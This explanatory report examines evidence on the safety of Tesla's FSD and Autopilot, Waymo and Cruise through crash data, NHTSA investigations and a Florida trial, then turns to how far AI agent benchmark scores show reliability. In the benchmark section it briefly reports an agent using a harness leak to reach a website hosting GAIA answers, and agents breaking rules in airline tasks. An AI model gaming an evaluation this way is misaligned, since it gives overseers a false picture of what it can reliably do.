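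These omissions could easily matter. For manually driven Teslas, the crash rate on local roads is nearly five times the rate on highways. If road type makes that much difference, weather and time of day might account for a good part of a twofold gap, but nobody can say how much without the missing data.

The cars still differ in age. The FSD figures cover only Teslas with the company's latest computer, while the 25 billion manual miles evidently include many older cars. Owners who choose to use FSD may also be more or less careful drivers than those who don't.

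Some FSD crashes may also be missing from the count. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that a driver facing an unexpected hazard can need longer than five seconds to take over and respond, so a crash that began with an FSD error may be counted as a manual-driving crash.

A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data. These gaps make any comparison with national records unfair, because police report such crashes anyway. They matter less when Tesla compares its self-driving cars with its manually driven ones, since a crash can destroy the equipment in either.

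Outsiders can't measure either problem, but they can work out how large the two would have to be to erase Tesla's road-matched advantage. Tesla would have to be missing about 370 major FSD collisions in ten months, almost as many as it counted. That seems unlikely from the five-second rule alone, but more plausible when combined with a preference for easy miles.

Finally, even with perfect data, Tesla's figures could not show how often FSD would crash on its own, because every car using it has a person in the driver's seat who is supposed to prevent its mistakes. When the driver takes over in time, the mistake does not appear in the crash count. Tesla is therefore comparing people who have FSD with people who don't. If the selection problems turn out to be small, the figures are some evidence that supervised driving works.

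Tesla's best evidence is probably that FSD's rate of major collisions on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. Tesla released a major new version of FSD at the end of 2024. New customers or easier trips could explain some of the fall, but better software is the most obvious explanation. FSD's collision rate on highways showed no clear change.

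Koopman concluded in November 2025 that a proper comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving with it off. Tesla's later file breaks the results down by road type, and FSD does better on all four types. This makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous but doesn't rule it out, and Tesla still publishes no rate for deaths.

### What Tesla told European regulators

Tesla used its US figures when it sought approval to sell FSD in Europe. In November 2024 it sent the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, a link to its safety report and wrote that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026.

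Soon afterwards a Tesla policy manager, Ivan Komusanac, asked Swedish regulators for a similar approval and attached a slide presentation, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. In the slides, Tesla claimed that its cars on FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

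The estimate of 32,000 assumes that a Tesla on FSD replaces every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The first assumption is unrealistic, and the second relies on the flawed ratio. The estimate also assumes that deaths would fall by the same proportion as airbag crashes. Tesla has not shown this, and its automatic reporting is most likely to miss the most lethal crashes.

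The regulators who replied to Reuters did not endorse the figures. RDW said that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and does its own tests. It did not say whether it had assessed the US data. Anders Eriksson of the Swedish Transport Agency declined to comment on Tesla's numbers but said that Swedish regulators "look beyond headline figures". Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, answering Tesla owners who had quoted the safety report, wrote that the figures were "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident statistics. A Greek regulator was more receptive and cited data from across the Atlantic that showed a very large drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

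RDW's conclusion was much weaker than Tesla's claim. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW called FSD "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", given how strictly it monitors the driver. That compares FSD with rival products and doesn't establish whether FSD is safer than a person driving without such a system.

Tesla also gave regulators European data, which came from its own engineering drivers because it had no European customers using FSD before the Dutch approval. They drove 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. Ordinary Tesla drivers in North America have a major collision about once every 2 million miles, so they would probably also drive that far without one.

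With so few miles, Tesla relied on substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers found no evidence in this work that FSD prevents fatal crashes. They said hard braking has some connection with danger, but honking and indicator use are poor guides to it. Software that signals before every turn will score well on indicator use even if it misjudges gaps in traffic.

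Tesla has since collected data from European customers. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* reports the company's claim that FSD cars had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, based on more than 100 million km of driving between April and August 2026. FSD cars had only 12 collisions, so given chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8. The figures also have the same selection problems as the American ones, though they compare Teslas with Teslas in the same five countries. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

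### Does driver assistance reduce crashes at all?

RDW said that correct use of driver assistance makes "a positive contribution to road safety". The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels campaign group, challenged this in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*. The paper argues that research has found no convincing evidence of a benefit beyond what automatic braking and lane-departure prevention provide, though it notes that US and European systems differ.

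According to Koopman, the insurers' research body, IIHS, similarly regards features like FSD as conveniences rather than safety features. Koopman adds that Tesla's record in insurance claims for injuries and medical costs is unimpressive, which would be odd if its cars were really seven times safer.

Insurance records include a car's crashes whether driver assistance was on or off, so unlike Tesla's figures, they don't look better when drivers use the system only on easy roads. But a benefit is hard to see in these records when people seldom use the feature. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, FSD accounted for only about 7% of the miles. If it halved crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by less than 4%, and an insurer could easily miss that. The lack of a visible benefit is therefore strong evidence against "seven times safer" as a description of Tesla's cars, but only weak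 evidence against the idea that FSD helps while it is on.

General Motors claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, its Level 2 highway system. Teslas on FSD have major highway collisions at a rate that would produce about 80 over that distance, so GM's count is probably zero largely because it includes only at-fault crashes. Koopman points out that such a figure can't be used as a crash rate.

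### How Waymo makes its comparison

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so their crash counts directly measure the automated service. The company is also less able to select easy miles after the fact, because the car drives the whole trip.

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusting for the road types and neighbourhoods where its cars travel. It counts the same outcomes for both groups, such as crashes that set off an airbag or cause a serious injury. It also publishes peer-reviewed studies with outside researchers and describes the weaknesses of its data. John Scanlon, a Waymo safety researcher, told Reuters, "You need very specific research questions and very specific conclusions."

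Waymo's latest results cover 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's September figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 expected for human drivers. Chance variation in Waymo's count gives the reduction a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 84%, which doesn't account for any error in the human benchmark. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure is less precise because serious crashes are much rarer.

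IIHS published an independent check in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a rough interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction. This reduction and Waymo's own figure of 82% are both large, but they come from different sets of miles, and Waymo's covers only injury crashes.

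### Objections to Waymo's figures

David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, and the two senators who wrote to NHTSA about Tesla cited the article. Doubts about Waymo's record are strongest for deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so the national average would predict only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a difference of one or two could be luck. Waymo responds by measuring serious injuries and airbag crashes, which are more common. Fewer of those very probably means fewer deaths, but not necessarily in the same proportion.

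Waymo's employees also help write its studies, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Peer reviewers can check a method, but they can't easily check whether a company has recorded every crash. The IIHS study addresses this concern better, since insurers pay for crashes and have little reason to favor a robotaxi firm. But Hughes (2026) objected in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

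The choice of human benchmark also matters. The IIHS result varied widely by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as the exception. With only about 64 crashes across several cities, some of this variation may be chance. Still, a passenger in San Francisco would learn little from a single national figure.

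NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so researchers may raise the human crash rate to compensate. If Waymo's 82% reduction includes such an adjustment, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74%.

The age of the cars may be a bigger problem, and it applies to Waymo as well as Tesla. Waymo's cars are newer than most of the vehicles around them, and Reuters says Waymo's method adjusts for place and road type but mentions no adjustment for age. Tesla's data suggest that newer cars with active safety features go about 2.3 times as far between major collisions as old ones without them. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes means its cars go 5.6 times as far between them as human drivers do. Dividing 5.6 by 2.3 leaves about 2.4, so Waymo would still have nearly 60% fewer injury crashes per mile. This correction is crude and probably too large, because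 many of the human-driven cars in Waymo's cities already have those features.

Crash rates also leave out some of what can go wrong. Yarin and Anand, two former Lyft safety managers, accept in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that robotaxis crash less than people do, but point out that a ride can go badly without the car hitting anything. For example, a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance doesn't add to the crash count.

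## What have crash investigations found about Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and robotaxis?

Investigations can explain why a car crashed, which crash rates can't. Investigators have to work out what the sensors detected, what the software did and where the driver was looking. NHTSA does this when it suspects a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates selected accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Lawyers for injured people can also demand a company's records in court.

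Investigators have documented drivers who stopped watching the road while Autopilot steered, cars using Full Self-Driving that kept going when glare or fog had impaired their cameras, and robotaxis that passed school buses as children were boarding. These cases are strong evidence of how the systems fail but weak evidence of how often, because investigators start from the failures and rarely know how many trips went well.

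### How a defect investigation works

Most NHTSA cases begin with owners' complaints, manufacturers' crash reports or news stories, but anyone can petition the agency. In September 2026 someone sent it three video links and asked it to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones. Sixteen days later the agency opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the petition.

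NHTSA starts a case with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators question the manufacturer and look for similar incidents. If their concern grows, they move to an engineering analysis, with deeper technical tests and comparisons with other makers' cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA typically finishes this stage within 18 months, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. A software recall usually means an over-the-air update, so the car may not need to go in for service. If the trouble continues, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate. Opening any of these steps does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

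The agency can demand far more than companies publish. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, it asked for video of each incident, an explanation of the software's decisions and a record of any help from remote staff. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, an exposure figure that outsiders usually lack. A company that fails to answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million.

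### The crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, a standing NHTSA order has also required companies to report certain crashes without waiting for an investigation. For driver-assistance systems, these include crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of automated driving systems must also report many minor collisions. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the order covers some crashes that fall outside the five-second window in Tesla's own statistics.

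A report under the order shows that the system was on shortly before a crash, not that it caused the crash. The reports don't include mileage, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. Comparing raw counts between carmakers is also unreliable, because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while a maker with less connected cars may learn of a crash only when a customer complains or sues.

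Tesla also asks NHTSA to withhold key details as confidential, including its descriptions of what happened. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified the crashes but questioned how much the public can learn from such redacted records. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 with driver assistance on ran a stop sign and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. Running a stop sign is a failure of FSD, which Tesla designed to stop at them, but a known limit of basic Autopilot, so interpreting such a crash can depend on knowing which system was on.

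Despite these gaps, the order has been useful. It led NHTSA to investigate FSD in poor visibility, and none of the nine crashes the agency listed in that investigation came from an owner's complaint.

### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. An attentive driver would usually notice parked fire engines and police cars with flashing lights, so the agency examined the drivers' behavior as well as the software's.

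NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. It sorted the remaining 467 in its closing summary as follows.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 |
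| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |

In 59 crashes, NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. A car at 62 mph covers about 455 feet in five seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes firmly can stop in about 300 feet.

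NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use almost anywhere. It wrote that this combination created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency based this view on wreckage and vehicle logs, and did not need to decide whether any advertisement was misleading.

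These findings do not establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Inattentive people crash ordinary cars too, and NHTSA did not have the mileage data to compare crash rates. Some crashes with Autopilot on also have little to do with the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

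In December 2023, while NHTSA's investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the US. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on driver attention. NHTSA closed the main case four months later and opened a recall query the same week, because cars with the new software had also crashed. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Reuters still listed the query as active in May 2026.

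### FSD in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Its software is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. Without that warning, the driver may not take over in time.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had found nine such crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency's closing memo for that stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not recognise that glare or something in the air had impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a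 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improved warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" technique eliminated the problem of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it, and could not yet check the claim about glare against the cars on the road.

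Nine crashes is a small number for the 2.4 million cars the evaluation covered. It is probably an undercount, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. Even with a complete count, judging whether FSD handles glare worse than people do would require knowing how many miles FSD drives in glare and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

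On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it to about 3.2 million cars. Electrek reported that the agency was looking at six more incidents that might be related. If the analysis takes the usual 18 months, NHTSA will decide around September 2027 whether to seek a recall. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* also describes the upgrade as a possible basis for a recall, and the case had gone no further.

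### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws. Tesla had already recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could, among other things, roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars. According to a Xinhua report on Sina Auto (2026), the agency had 58 reports of FSD running red lights, driving into opposing lanes or committing similar violations. Fourteen involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle.

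The other 44 reports involved no crash, but they still matter for a company that plans to remove the driver, because in some of them a person may have prevented one. The 58 reports, from a fleet that drives billions of miles, cannot establish how often FSD runs a red light, because most drivers who stop it from doing so never tell NHTSA.

Tesla released a software update the week the inquiry opened. In May 2026, Reuters counted the inquiry among four active NHTSA investigations of FSD and Autopilot. According to Electrek, another of the four concerns Tesla's crash reporting.

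### What came out at the Florida trial

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. It happened two years before NHTSA's reporting order, but even a complete entry in the agency's database would have left out most of what a jury later heard.

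Jurors saw data recovered from the car that showed Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it did not have key crash data until a hacker working for the victims' side found them. Tesla's lawyers denied hiding anything.

McGee also testified that Autopilot had "failed him", and the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's descriptions of the system had led him to trust it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the judge's pretrial ruling mentioned a 2016 Tesla video with a caption saying the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged the footage. Testimony can provide evidence of what a driver believed, which no crash database records, but a driver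 who has killed someone has an obvious reason to share the blame.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's cruise control and kept the car from braking automatically, and he was not looking at the road. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that the company denied any design defect. Tesla also said that Musk's statements and the recovered data had prejudiced the jury, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

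Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) dates the verdict to 1 August 2025. The jury largely accepted the point about McGee, putting 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on him, according to iFeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $243 million. Most of that total reflects how the jury judged Tesla's conduct, so it is a poor measure of how far Autopilot caused the crash.

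The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (February 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and objects that the verdict would require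 carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard.

A reversal on any of these legal grounds would not change what the recovered data showed. But trials like this are rare. Tesla has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms, and the evidence in those cases has mostly stayed private.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Robotaxi investigations also depend heavily on what the company discloses. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

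Cruise told reporters about the first part. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but left it out of their public statements and first report to NHTSA. They did try to play the full video at meetings with officials. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that connection problems had probably disrupted the video at some of these meetings, and that the staff had not mentioned the dragging. The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this, but the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

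The missing detail, that the car drove on with a pedestrian under it, mattered most for judging the software. A human driver had started the accident, and a person driving the Cruise car might also have failed to stop in time, but few people would then have driven on. Engineers found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to move out of the lane. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change that behaviour.

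Anyone who relied on Cruise's first account would have known about the crash but not the software failure. In 2024 Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete reports. It also paid $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Waymo and the school buses

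In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a bus near children who were getting off. The problem involved no collisions before Waymo's recall.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on when it should have waited for the bus's passengers.

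Waymo's engineers found the fault behind its cars' illegal passing of school buses in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company had not filed a recall when Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it planned to. She also asked whether it would stop driving at school times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 violations. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

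By late January Austin had documented 23 school bus violations by Waymo cars, some of them after Waymo's recall, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB opened its own investigation. The NTSB's preliminary account of one incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), points to a different cause from the fault described in the recall. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo may therefore have fixed the recall fault and still had cars passing buses for other reasons.

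On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had found came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The weekly rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. For example, if there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 25 in the 36 or so school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two thirds.

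The actual numbers could also be much worse for Waymo. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA has withheld the total as confidential and quotes Waymo's reply that the company has received no citations since March. If the incidents themselves stopped in March, they all happened within about four months, and the fix did much less at first than the example suggests.

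Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January had human drivers, and four of those five passed while the Waymo car was stopped. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing contains no figures for human drivers or Waymo cars.

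## What does an AI agent's benchmark score say about its reliability?

Buyers of AI agents seldom have accident reports to read, and vendors mostly offer them benchmark scores. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model it released in September 2026, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the figure, but also gives a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same test with different software around it. Neither score shows whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again.

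### How a score comes about

A score depends on the tasks, the harness, the grader and the number of attempts. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, and the grader decides whether the result counts as a success.

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of coding agents, is a typical case. It has 500 problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and edits the code. The grader then runs tests the agent has not seen to check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works, and the agent has to pass them all.

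Changes to any of these parts can raise the score without improving the agent, often by accident. The main danger with the tasks is that the model saw the answers during training. Developers also leave out some tasks, usually because of technical problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 when it runs the benchmark itself, and calculates that this could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

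A benchmark's harness can leak the answers to the agent. When Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton audited their own harness, they found three leaks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The answer to each task was in a folder that the agent could open, the file paths revealed the name of the test, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosts the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how the group closed all three leaks.

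Benchmark grading can be too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because doing nothing also leaves the booking database as it should be.

Extra attempts help most on hard tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries (pass@8), but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). A programmer who reviews eight drafts and keeps the best one benefits from a high pass@8, while an airline that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^8.

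### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs on each level compared with human players, so a model that finishes a level but takes many more actions than people do scores lower.

ARC Prize, the organisation that designed the test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

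OpenAI's next Astra model showed a similar gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard harness. Scores in the standard harness had risen by fewer than eight points in eleven weeks, compared with the gain of about 30 points from changing the harness.

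Even the ranking of vendors can depend on the harness. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra. But in the standard harness, Fable 5.2 led with 79%, according to another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

It isn't obvious which figure a buyer should prefer. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in August, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one setup without provider-specific settings. Both arguments seem right. Testers should hold the harness constant when comparing models, but use the customer's harness to predict what that customer will get. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*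 points out, any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapted setup, so the 99.9% is within a customer's reach.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. News coverage, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score in that same harness, 62.7%, which is still about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

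Outside developers can also raise scores by changing the harness, the software around the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the test's public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since they used more reasoning to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Comparing an older model's score from January with a newer model's from March would therefore overstate the newer model's improvement.

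### Ninety percent, eight times in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so a business that gives it eight jobs a day would see at least one failure on more than half of days. If the agent succeeded in 99% of its runs, the chance of a day without failures would rise to about 92%.

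In practice, repeated runs of a task are correlated, because some tasks are consistently easy for an agent and others are consistently hard. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 20% averages 90%. It has about an 80% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a randomly chosen task, compared with 43% if every run had an independent 90% chance of success.

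This is mostly good news for a buyer, because people can take over the hard tasks. It doesn't help a company whose eight daily jobs are a random mix, since the chance that all eight succeed is still 43%. If the day's jobs resemble each other, for example because they all use the same odd file format, failures will cluster, so the company will have more perfect days and more very bad ones.

Retries also help less than they would under the coin-toss model. If every run had an independent 10% chance of failing, a second attempt would fix nine out of ten failures. For the agent with the hard and easy tasks, it would fix only half, because all of that agent's failures come from tasks it fails half the time.

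Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that when an agent fails an office task, a retry tends to give the same wrong answer, and models from rival labs fail the same task in the same way. If so, asking a second model to check the first will catch fewer errors than it would if the models failed in different ways. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

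### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

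The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and calculated twelve measures from these runs.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
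| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score, which combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier-based measure. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

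Reliability rose much less than accuracy. On the Princeton tracker, which averages results from τ-bench and GAIA, accuracy ranges from 17% for the weakest agent to 80% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench and barely more reliable on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

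After its first results, the team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability also varies with the kind of work. In Princeton's *Agent* profile, GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The tracker does not yet cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the large gains in ability since the summer made agents more reliable.

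### Reading the reliability numbers

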